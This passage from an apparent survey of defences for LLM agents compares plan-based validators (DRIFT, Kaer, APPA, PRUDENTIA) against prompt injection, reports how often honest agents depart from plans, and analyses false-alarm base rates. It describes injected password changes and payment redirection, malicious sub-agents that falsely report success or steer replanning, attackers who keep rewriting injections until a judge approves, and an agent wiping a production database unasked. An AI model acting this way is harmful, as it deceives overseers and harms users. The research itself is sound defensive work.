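Once a validator detects a departure from the plan, the system has to respond. Suppose the agent tries to pay the December bill and the bank replies that it has emailed a one-time password, as a bank in *AgentDyn* does. The agent now needs to open the inbox, which is not in the plan. In attack A, the agent proposes a password change, which is also not in the plan. The system can block the call, ask the user, repair the affected part of the plan, write a new plan or abandon the task. Blocking is safe in both cases, but in the first it leaves the bill unpaid. To continue the task, the system must tell the two departures apart, and an attacker who can influence that decision can get around the plan.

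*Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that general-purpose agents cannot avoid this problem. In one example, an agent has to plot last week's sales, but the billing service has replaced the data's address in the plan with a new one. Permissions may have to change too, since an agent investigating a crash may learn only during the task which log file it needs to read.

### How DRIFT judges a departure

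DRIFT, the flexible defence by Li and colleagues, compares each call with its ordered list of functions and its argument checklists. If a function departs from the list, the response depends on the function's privilege class, which a language model assigns from the tool's description:

- Read functions only access data, for example to fetch the inbox. The validator approves these automatically.
- Write functions create, change or delete data, such as the user's account details.
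- Execute functions interact with a third party, for example by sending an email.

A language model judges departures in the write and execute classes. It receives the user's request, the original list of functions and the current list with the proposed call. If it decides that the agent is still working on the user's task, the system approves the call and adds it to the list and the checklist. Otherwise the system asks the user. Li and colleagues counted every such question as a refusal, so their results apply to DRIFT with no user available to answer.

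Under these rules, the agent can immediately open the inbox to find the one-time password. The password change in attack A goes to the judge, which should refuse it. The judge receives function names but not the contents of the bill, so the attacker cannot give it instructions directly. Attack B matches the plan, as it does under CCA, so that payment is never sent to the judge.

DRIFT also has an injection isolator, a language model that reads each tool result and lists any instructions that conflict with the user's request. Software then removes those instructions before the result enters the agent's memory. This can stop attacks that involve no unplanned tool call, such as hidden text that makes the agent recommend a particular hotel.

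### What each part of DRIFT contributes

Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time to an agent running GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. The figures average the benchmark's four settings.

| Parts in use | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Plan and judged departures | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
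| Plan, judged departures and isolator | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |
| Isolator only | 61.49% | 50.09% | 8.96% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but lowered utility by 20 percentage points. Allowing departures recovered 15 of those points but more than doubled the attack success rate. Adding the isolator reduced the attack success rate to below that of the fixed plan alone.

The isolator was also quite effective on its own, so the final 1.35% depends partly on a model's ability to recognise hostile text. The attack success rate rose by less than one point under the two adaptive attacks that Li and colleagues tried.

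Fixed plans failed mainly on longer tasks. Success rates with fixed and flexible plans followed similar trends up to two steps. At three or more steps, success fell sharply with fixed plans but remained stable with flexible ones. Banking was the only setting without a significant gap between the two types of plan. The December bill task takes two calls, so it is the kind of task that gains least from flexibility.

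Li and colleagues also selected six AgentDojo tasks in which the user delegates the instructions to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do whatever an email says. The agent completed 25.7% of these with no defense, 17.8% with DRIFT and none with CaMeL. However, DRIFT's judge has little basis for its decisions in such tasks, because almost any action could serve a request to follow an email.

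Comparing DRIFT with Progent suggests that the judge's question should be narrow. With GPT-4o, the two defences had similar attack success rates on AgentDojo, 1.66% for DRIFT and 2.20% for Progent. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Progent's rate rose to 9.39%, while DRIFT's was 1.35%. Progent relies on the model to decide when the policy should change and to write the new one, whereas DRIFT uses it to sort a tool into one of three classes and to answer yes or no about a departure, which a weak model can do more reliably.

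### Free reads and accumulating approvals

Approving reads automatically is risky because a read adds to the agent's context and can change what it does next. A short injection in the bill could send the agent to a web page with a longer, more persuasive one. It could also make the agent open the inbox and read a password reset code. The code would then be in the agent's context, and a later planned step, such as an email to the user's accountant, could send it outside the system.

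Reading can itself leak the data. A language model might reasonably class a tool that fetches web pages as read-only, but the address the tool requests can contain the reset code, and whoever runs the website will see it. The classes also depend on tool descriptions, so a malicious supplier could describe a harmful tool as read-only.

Approved calls stay in the plan, which raises a different problem. DRIFT's judge still receives the original list, which should help it detect when the agent has moved far from the task. But a hijacked agent may get many attempts. If the judge wrongly approves 5% of harmful departures and its errors are independent, an attacker with ten attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one approval.

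*Architecting Secure AI Agents* recommends that a judge see only a structured record of the plan and the proposed change, never the raw text from the environment. In the billing example, the judge would see a proposal to replace one address with another. DRIFT comes fairly close to this design, but *Architecting Secure AI Agents* warns that an adaptive attacker may still steer the agent's sequence of actions until the judge accepts it. The paper aims for such judges to defeat low-effort attacks and make others harder, which does not guarantee security.

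### Replanning from a fixed list of reasons

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) restricts what reaches the planner much further. In the teams it studies, a central program called the orchestrator assigns subtasks to agents and replans when one of them fails. An agent normally explains its failure in its own words, so a malicious agent can use the explanation to dictate the new plan. In Kaer, the agent can only choose from a fixed list of reasons, such as "information not found" or "endpoint access denied".

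An agent can report 12 of the 13 reasons on the list. The system records the other one when an agent fails to respond in time. Even if an agent could combine its 12 reasons freely, it would have only 4,095 possible reports. The planner never sees the agent's text or the output of any subtask.

The planner must then build its repair from seven operations. It can run a subtask again, give it a new instruction, new permissions or a different agent, add or remove a subtask, or change which earlier outputs a subtask receives. It cannot alter completed subtasks. Software accepts the new plan only if each agent uses permissions that it offers and the task policy allows, and each agent's output goes only to agents allowed to receive it. A permission outside the policy requires the user's authorisation for that particular subtask and agent. The system also limits how many failures it will repair,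 so an agent cannot ask for changes indefinitely.

Mallick and colleagues built Cintra, a benchmark of 14 tasks that each contain an unexpected obstacle, such as a shop's website that limits how many requests a client can make. In the attack trials, the agent that reads files is malicious and pursues one of 14 goals. The researchers ran each system through 70 ordinary trials and 820 attack trials per model. Magentic-One has no defence, while ControlValve fixes the permitted order of agents and a set of rules before execution.

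| System | GPT-5.6 Sol: utility | GPT-5.6 Sol: attack success | DeepSeek V4 Pro: utility | DeepSeek V4 Pro: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 65.0% | 84.3% | 49.9% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 30.2% | 54.3% | 21.3% |
| Kaer with free-text reports | 74.3% | 24.3% | 51.4% | 27.7% |
| Kaer | 64.3% | 7.7% | 41.4% | 20.1% |

The last two rows differ only in how a failing agent reports to the planner. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the fixed list prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded with free text, but it lowered utility by 10 points. Kaer mostly failed on tasks where the planner needed a fact an agent had discovered, such as the location of some data. The bank's one-time password would probably cause the same problem, because an agent could report that the bank refused access, but not that the password was waiting in the inbox.

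Most of the remaining attacks did not involve replanning. A malicious agent reported success and put its instruction in the output, which the next agent read. Sometimes it did no work but reported that it had finished. Mallick and colleagues added a language model that checks each output and can reject it only by choosing reasons from the same list. When the malicious agent always reported success, this check raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% on both GPT-5.6 models they tested.

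A careful attacker could also choose the reasons it gives to obtain a useful repair. For example, it might receive other agents' outputs by repeatedly reporting that an input is missing. Mallick and colleagues acknowledge that Kaer's policies and cap on repairs limit this attack but do not prevent it.

### Making a blocked call permissible

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, start from the blocked call and work out what would make it acceptable. APPA gives the agent's session a label (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people allowed to see its data and *t* is its level of trust. When the agent reads something labelled (*R*′, *t*′), the session's label becomes

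(*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

Reading can therefore only narrow what the agent may do, whereas in DRIFT it costs nothing. If the agent reads an untrusted bill, the whole session becomes untrusted, and a payment tool that requires a trusted session will refuse the call. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no amount of further reading can clear such a block. APPA instead tells the agent which of the following routes apply:

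- If the call lacks a prerequisite, the agent can complete that step.
- A person or another registered authority can approve the call.
- Trusted software can transform the data, for example by removing secrets.
- The agent can do the risky reading in a disposable copy of the session, provided it does so before the main session reads the data.

An approval covers one call with exactly the arguments shown and leaves the session's label unchanged. Unlike an approval in DRIFT, it therefore cannot widen the agent's later permissions.

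Much like CaMeL's quarantined model, the disposable copy must answer in a format fixed in advance, such as a number within a range or a choice from a list, and never in free text. Attack B is still possible if the format allows an account number.

Before running a call, APPA also calculates the label that the call would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one operation, because a check on the session's current label would allow the email and register the confidential data only after it was sent.

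On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 corporate workflows, APPA completed 88% to 90% of trials with each of three models, and no attack succeeded in 600 trials. Without the protection, the models completed 90% to 92.5% of trials, and attacks succeeded 30% to 39.5% of the time. Much of APPA's completion rate depends on its recovery routes. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate fell to 35.0% when the system stopped suggesting these routes and to 56.5% when it could not create disposable copies. These results depend on people having labelled every relevant tool correctly, and repeated runs of 20 workflows cover a limited range of work.

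### When to repair, replan or abandon

Kaer and APPA limit which changes are possible, but do not say which change is best. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, treats this as an economic choice. Let *n* be the number of remaining actions in the plan and *d* the share of them that a disruption affects, directly or through their dependence on other actions. The values of repairing, replanning and abandoning are

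*U*ᵣ(*d*) = *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*ᵣ(*d*) − *σδ*ᵣ(*d*)*n*

*U*ₚ = *V* − *c*ₚ − *σδ*ₚ*n*

*U*ₐ = *W*

Here *V* is the value of completing the best available new plan, Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is, *c* is the cost of making the revision, and *δ* is how much of the plan changes. *W* is the value of the alternative, such as handing the task to a person. The stability price *σ* is the cost of each change to people or agents who were relying on the old plan.

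Repair costs more as the damage grows, while the cost of replanning stays the same. Under Tewari's assumptions, the best policy is therefore to repair up to some threshold of damage and replan above it, or to abandon the task if a new plan is worth less than *W*. If repair has a combined cost of 10*d*, replanning costs 3 and the stability price *σ* is zero, the threshold is 30% of the plan. It rises to 58% if *σ* is 0.5, 10 actions remain, replanning changes 80% of the plan and repair changes 40% × *d*. If *σ* is high enough, repair is better than replanning at any level of damage.

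The plan's structure matters as well. If one randomly chosen action breaks, the expected number of actions to recheck is

1 + *R*(*G*)/*n*

where *R*(*G*) is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or indirectly. For ten actions in a single chain, this is 5.5 actions. For two independent chains of five, it is 3, so repair is more likely to be worthwhile.

The model also includes "patch debt", the constraints that accumulate as an agent repeatedly repairs the same plan. Once the debt is large enough, rebuilding the plan takes less work than repairing it again. This is a reason, separate from security, not to extend a plan through one approval after another.

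Tewari's numerical tests confirm the algebra but do not measure agents at work. More importantly for a declared plan, the model does not include an attacker, who could deliberately cause a failure to force a revision. A planner that reads the failure message might then follow instructions in it. A designer could count that risk among the drawbacks of replanning. The theory predicts that when replanning has almost no drawbacks, the only reason left to keep a plan is that others depend on it, such as a user who has approved it or a validator that relies on its trusted origin.

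### Asking a person

A person can approve a departure when neither a rule nor a model can resolve it, but the benefit depends on how often the person has to step in. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by researchers mainly at Microsoft, proposes two measures. The first is the total number of human interventions in tasks that the agent completes. The second, TCR@*k*, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* interventions each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with none.

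The study compared four agents on AgentDojo. The first, a basic agent, asks before every consequential action. The second tracks where data came from and asks only when an action breaks a security policy. The third, FIDES, is an earlier Microsoft defence that also hides untrusted data from the planner. The fourth, PRUDENTIA, adds a planner that knows the policies. The results below are for the model o3-mini.

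| Agent | Completed without human help | Interventions across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with data tracking | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 interventions and FIDES needed 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%). Better planning can considerably reduce the human attention an agent needs. The reduction is greatest when the task does not depend on untrusted text. On WASP, a benchmark in which the agent comments on or upvotes a post, PRUDENTIA needed no interventions.

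PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten consequential actions, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the agent may then act on anything in the email, which gives its author considerable power. This is risky if the email contains text that the model can read but the user cannot see. APPA's single-call approvals avoid that risk but would require ten decisions.

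The Microsoft study measured interventions when there were no attacks and assumed that a person would stop any harmful call. Evidence from Claude Code, a programming agent, makes that assumption doubtful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

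The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in promoting the classifier, which it was making the default. Still, the decline during a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue. If a system asks about every small departure, the user may end up approving attack A.

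Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of those rejections may concern the quality of the proposed work, so the figure doesn't measure how well people detect attacks. But it suggests that a system should ask users only about a few substantial decisions. Claude Code's auto mode does something like this. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

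### Plan approval in coding tools

Several coding agents let users approve a whole plan before work begins. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent explores the code and drafts a plan for approval before editing anything. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar stage in which the agent can read files but not modify them. Claude Code also blocks edits until the user approves a plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

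Software does not appear to enforce the plan after the user approves it. In Claude Code, the permission mode determines which types of action the agent may take without asking. One mode allows file edits and common file commands, whether or not the plan mentions those files. Users can add rules that forbid certain tools or require the agent to ask first, but these rules also apply to tools and commands, not to steps in the plan. Snowflake's agent mode gives the agent full access to all its tools. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does check whether actions match the user's intent, so it might stop a flagrant departure. However, it targets harmful actions and could allow a harmless edit that the user never approved.

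Unlike DRIFT's planner, these agents read the project before they plan, so an injection in a project file can influence the plan. The user then has to catch the attack when reviewing the plan.

A developer could check each tool call against the plan. Claude Code can run a hook, a program supplied by the developer, before each tool call, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the hook can deny the call. It would be harder to turn a plan written in ordinary prose into something that a program can compare with a call.

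## How often honest agents leave their plans

A validator that flags departures from a plan is useful only if honest agents, meaning those nobody has hijacked, mostly keep to their plans. Otherwise, it interrupts legitimate work, and its alarms are weak evidence of an attack. Most of the evidence on how often honest agents depart from their plans comes from programming agents with advisory plans, which no software enforces.

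### Plans in real coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the agents' stated plans with the log of tool calls. Of the sessions, 2,646 had both a log and a recoverable plan. On average, the agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps.

To make the comparison, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned step and every tool call into six types, such as reading, writing and executing. They defined the divergence between a plan *P* and a log *L* as

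Div(*P*, *L*) = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

where |*P*| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order, with other steps allowed in between.

Suppose the plan for the December bill is to read the file and send the money, and each tool counts as its own type. An honest agent reads the file, finds the amount odd and stops to ask the user. One of the two planned steps occurs, so the divergence is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. In attack A, the agent reads the file, changes the password and then sends the money. Both planned steps occur in order, so the divergence is 1 − 2/2 = 0. The formula doesn't count added actions. That suits a study of whether agents do what they said they would, but a hijacker usually needs the agent to add an action.

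The mean divergence was 0.36, higher than the share of abandoned steps because divergence also counts steps the agent performed out of order.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that 87% of the agents' actions appeared in no stated plan. They warn against concluding that agents mostly act outside their plans, because the median plan had six steps and the median session had 59 actions. Even if every step matched one action, 53 of the 59 actions, or 90%, would be left over. But a validator that allowed only listed actions would have to flag most of an ordinary session whatever the reason for the mismatch, so the plans that coding agents write for their own use are too sparse to serve as lists of permitted calls.

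The 27.7% figure is rough. A language model extracted the planned steps from the agents' prose, and when the researchers checked 50 passages by hand, they judged that 33 of the 171 extracted steps were not in the text. The model had sometimes recorded a description of a fix as a planned step. Invented steps may make agents look less faithful to their plans than they were. Sorting actions into only six types has the opposite effect, because an edit to the wrong file still matches a planned edit.

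The plans also came from two sources, task lists and prose plans, which agreed poorly. Agents usually wrote task lists early, in terms close to the user's request, and prose plans later, after reading some of the code. In the 535 sessions that had both, the agreement score was 0.275, where 1 is perfect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled the two and did not test whether agents departed from one more than the other. An agent that writes its plan halfway through a task can account for early surprises, so agents might well depart more often from a plan fixed before they start.

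Next they tested whether divergence predicted that the developer would later change or remove lines the agent had written, and found no association (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). They consider this interval narrow enough to treat the result as a real null, though it allows a moderate effect in either direction. Developers also rewrite code for many reasons besides an agent's mistakes. Still, the result doesn't support treating a departure from the plan as a sign of bad work. A validator that stopped these agents whenever they left their plans would apparently have interrupted good sessions about as often as bad ones.

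### Agents with an assigned workflow

The results are more favourable to plans in Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, who examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair faults in software. Its standard instructions contain a plan with four phases. The agent should navigate the code to find the fault, reproduce the fault with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues scored each run on three measures:

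- **Phase compliance** is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. An agent that navigates, patches and submits scores 2/4.
- **Order compliance** is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. An agent that reproduces the fault before navigating, then patches and validates, scores 3/4.
- **Phase fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases that are in the plan, the run or both. An agent that completes all four phases and also runs the project's existing tests scores 4/5.

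The overall score is the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Applied to the two-step plan for the bill, the measures give these results:

| What the agent does | Divergence | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the bill, pays it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the bill, stops to ask the user | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
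| Reads the bill, changes the password, pays (attack A) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Reads the bill, pays the attacker's account (attack B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Phase fidelity detects the password change, which divergence misses. But the hijacked agent in attack A still gets a better overall score than the honest agent that stops to ask. Fidelity also counts each kind of unplanned action only once, so twenty password changes would score the same as one. These measures describe how honest agents vary, and a good score is not evidence that an agent is free of an attacker's influence.

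Compliance varied widely among the study's four models. The table shows average scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, when SWE-agent repeated the plan to the model every five steps. The first three columns cover only tasks the agent solved.

| Model | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall, solved tasks | Overall, unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
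| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Devstral-small went through all the phases in order but added work of its own, mostly running existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped phases. A validator calibrated on one of these models would misjudge the other. Some of DeepSeek-R1's low scores probably come from a malfunction. When Liu and colleagues altered the plan, it often produced badly formatted tool calls, and the run ended after repeated errors.

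### Whether following the plan helps

With the standard plan and no reminders, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely on tasks they solved than on tasks they failed. DeepSeek-V3 showed a difference in the same direction, but it could easily have been chance. GPT-5 mini showed the reverse, but not significantly. It tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy problems and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, so its most compliant runs were often on the problems it was most likely to fail. Task difficulty can distort a simple comparison of solved and failed tasks for any model.

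Changing the plan is a better test. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, all four models solved fewer tasks, although Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved only slightly fewer because they followed much the same workflow without instructions. An incomplete plan reduced success more than having no plan. Adding sensible phases early in the task could also reduce success if the model did not normally work that way.

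The models also solved some tasks only when they had no plan. Repeated runs confirmed 4 to 16 such tasks per model. In the cases the researchers inspected, the standard plan led the agent to write a faulty test, and the agent then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers suspect that the model may have seen some of these solutions in training, so the cases are not clear proof that skipping the test was good judgment.

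Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models but clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. The reminders may have helped the other models mainly by keeping them on the task. Liu and colleagues conclude that designers should use compliance as a signal and not try to maximise it, since an agent can have good reasons to adapt a plan.

Average compliance was 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software faults. That comparison used only 31 tasks, but it suggests that agents leave a general workflow more often when tasks are harder.

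### Why the two studies differ

The two studies measured departures from different kinds of plan, so their results are compatible. SWE-agent's developers wrote its plan in advance, with four broad phases that reflect long-standing practice in software repair. The agents in the real sessions wrote their own plans, with narrower steps that were often guesses about code they had only partly read. Agents may be right to abandon a wrong guess, but submitting an untested patch is usually a mistake.

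The studies also measured different outcomes. Liu and colleagues recorded whether the agent resolved the fault, while Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recorded whether a developer later edited the agent's work. Unlike in a benchmark with a fixed task, the developer in a real session may also change the request partway through, and the agent then has to drop some of its plan.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write their own plans and then attempt benchmark tasks with those plans in their instructions. The researchers counted a run as faithful only if every step they could check occurred in the declared order, but they allowed extra actions. Across three models and four benchmarks, the share of faithful runs ranged from 12% to 68%.

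Agents followed long plans much less often than short ones. On Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 carried out 73% of its shortest plans faithfully, but only 39% of those with four or five steps and 10% of those with eight to ten. The extra chances to deviate in a longer plan seem to explain only part of this decline. An agent that had a 90% chance of following each step would complete a three-step plan 73% of the time and a nine-step plan 39% of the time. Tasks that need long plans are probably also harder to predict.

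Oota and colleagues then had software enforce the structure of the plan. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because one form of enforcement executes several candidate plans and keeps the best result. Still, the increase is some evidence that some of an unsupervised agent's departures from its plan are not sensible adaptations.

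### Useful departures and harmful ones

In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) describe LivePlan, a monitor they built for SWE-agent to tell the two apart while the agent works. It uses fixed rules to detect ten kinds of "behavioural drift". When a rule applies, LivePlan gives the agent advice, which a second language model may write.

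LivePlan blocks an action only if the drift is serious, for example when the agent is about to submit a patch it has not validated or keeps repeating a cycle of actions. For milder drift, such as spending a long time in one phase or repeating a single action, LivePlan adds advice and lets the agent continue. After five consecutive blocks, it lets the next action through so it cannot stall the work indefinitely.

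Without LivePlan, 86% of ordinary runs on SWE-bench Pro and 78% on SWE-bench Verified contained at least one kind of drift. Most of the drift rules concern inefficiency, so these figures don't measure how often agents left their plans. The serious kinds of drift occurred in 56% and 40% of runs, respectively, which is still far too often to use them as a security alarm.

With LivePlan, success rates rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. The agents skipped fewer phases, but in some cases their phase fidelity fell. Liu and colleagues attribute this to useful work outside the plan, such as extra regression tests, which check that a patch has not broken something else. A strict validator would have blocked those tests. LivePlan's rules, by contrast, could let harmful extra actions through, because they check for missing phases and lack of progress. For example,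 an injected command that uploads a password file would not trigger a rule unless it was part of a loop.

Users also report harmful departures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in ways the user had not expected. In 11.5% of these reports, the agent departed from the expected course of execution, such as an approved plan, and in another 7.5% it extended the task without permission. One user's complaint, as paraphrased in the paper, was "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

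The researchers also used a language model to write short scenarios based on such reports. In one, a user asks an agent to stop creating certain notifications. The agent's plan includes an optional tool that the user can run later to delete old ones, but the agent runs a command that empties the production database. No attacker is involved, and a validator that compared the command with the plan could have prevented the loss.

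Neither percentage measures how often agents depart from their plans. People tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences and rarely report a session in which the agent did as it said. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it. The share of reports about agents ignoring instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026. Models may have become better at following instructions, but complaints about agents wasting time and money also grew, which would reduce the share of other complaints.

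### False alarms over a whole session

None of these studies measured how often a validator would wrongly flag an honest session. A rough estimate is possible from the 1.49% false positive rate that Gong and Deng report for PlanGuard and the median of 59 actions in the real coding sessions. If the rate applies to each action, and errors on different actions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

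1 − (1 − 0.0149)⁵⁹ ≈ 0.59

The validator would therefore flag about 59% of honest sessions. To flag only 5%, it would need an error rate of about 0.09% per action, one-seventeenth of PlanGuard's.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. Errors often cluster, because a validator that misjudges a command will probably misjudge it again when the agent repeats it. At the extreme, a validator that flags either every action in a session or none would flag only 1.49% of honest sessions. But Gong and Deng measured their rate on short requests that need a single call, and coding is much less predictable. A coding agent uses a few general tools repeatedly with different arguments, so most of its calls would probably go to PlanGuard's judge. Nobody has shown that the judge would be wrong only 1.49% of the time on such calls.

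The harm from a false alarm depends on how the validator responds. If the validator blocks one call and the agent finds another way, the user may lose only a few seconds. If the validator ends the session, more than half the work would never finish. If it asks the user, most users would have to answer a needless question in most sessions, and Claude Code's users already approve nearly every permission prompt they see.

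### Why most alarms can be false

A validator with a much lower false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. The argument comes from Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), who applied Bayes' theorem to systems that watch computer networks for intruders. If *I* is an intrusion and *A* an alarm, the probability that an alarm is real is

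P(*I*|*A*) = P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) + P(¬*I*) P(*A*|¬*I*)]

Here P(*A*|*I*) is the detection rate, P(*A*|¬*I*) is the false alarm rate, and P(*I*) is the base rate, the share of all events that are intrusions. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare intrusions are.

Axelsson considered a small office network with 100,000 events a day, of which two were intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions but raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless events, the operator would receive about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so 2% of alarms would be real. Even with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a third of alarms would be false. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. But research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose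 faith in a system if half its alarms were false.

The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose that attackers hijack one session in 1,000, and that a validator flags 95% of hijacked sessions and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 sessions:

- 100 are hijacked, and the validator flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the validator flags 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. Detecting every hijacked session would barely change that figure, but cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 16%. At the 59% false positive rate calculated earlier, about 1 alarm in 600 would be real.

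The base rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate surely differs between an agent that reads public web pages and one that reads only a company's own files. Successful hijackings of well-trained models may be much rarer, which would make a larger share of alarms false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the problem Axelsson described persisted and that the field still lacked a clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

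Under these assumptions, an alarm raises the probability that a session is hijacked from 0.1% to 1.9%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.005%, or 1 in 19,000. The increase may justify an automatic second check even if it does not justify human review. If the second check had the same error rates and made independent errors, about 27% of the sessions flagged by both would be hijacked. But two language models that read the same misleading text are unlikely to make independent errors.

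### Coarser plans and fewer checks

One way to reduce false alarms is to use a coarser plan, so that the validator makes fewer decisions. The median plan in the real coding sessions had six steps. If the validator judged each session as six broad steps and wrongly rejected each step 1.49% of the time, it would flag 8.6% of honest sessions instead of 59%. A coarse plan also leaves room for useful additions such as extra tests.

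It gives an attacker similar freedom, because a step such as "run the tests" requires a tool that executes commands, and the attacker can use an injection to misuse that tool within the permitted step.

The other way is to keep a detailed plan but check only consequential actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of the 355,942 actions in their sessions, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. If a validator checked only these and was wrong 1.49% of the time, it would raise about 17 false alarms across the 5,475 sessions that had a log, affecting at most 0.3% of them.

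The table shows the share of alarms that would be real under each design, assuming that the validator always detects 95% of hijacked sessions.

| Hijacked sessions | Every action checked (59% of honest sessions flagged) | Six broad steps checked (8.6% flagged) | Irreversible commands checked (0.3% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6% | 10% | 76% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.16% | 1.1% | 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.11% | 3.1% |

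Assuming 95% detection is generous to the last two designs, because both examine less of what the agent does. The pattern for irreversible commands covers forced changes to a shared code history, resets that discard work, and recursive deletions. It would miss an email that leaks a secret, and it might miss the command that emptied the database in Mittal and colleagues' scenario. Lower detection does not necessarily make the alarms less credible. If checking only irreversible commands caught half the hijacked sessions, 14% of alarms would still be real at a base rate of one in 1,000. But the other half of the attacks would succeed without an alarm.

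A fuller list of consequential actions would include payments, messages to outsiders and password changes. With three such actions in a typical session, the validator would flag about 4.4% of honest sessions, and the share of alarms that are real would return to about 2%. The benefit of selective checking therefore depends on how rare consequential actions are in the agent's work. It would be smaller for a banking assistant, whose main job is making payments, than for a coding agent, which rarely deletes anything.

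Consequential actions may also be harder to judge than average. With the December bill, the payment is the action worth checking, but the plan does not contain the account number. A validator that checked only payments would make fewer decisions, but they would be the kind it is most likely to get wrong.

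## Attacks that stay inside the plan and attackers who adapt

A validator can stop only actions that depart from the plan. An attacker who knows this can look for harmful actions that the plan allows, much as attackers once disguised harmful system calls as normal ones. If a language model decides which departures are acceptable, the attacker can also keep rewriting an injection until the model accepts it.

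### Four properties and the December bill

Qu and colleagues compare an agent to a compiler, which must preserve a program's meaning while translating it into machine instructions. They argue that an agent carries out the user's intent faithfully only if four properties hold.

| Property | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from the user | An email makes the agent forward files when the user wanted a summary |
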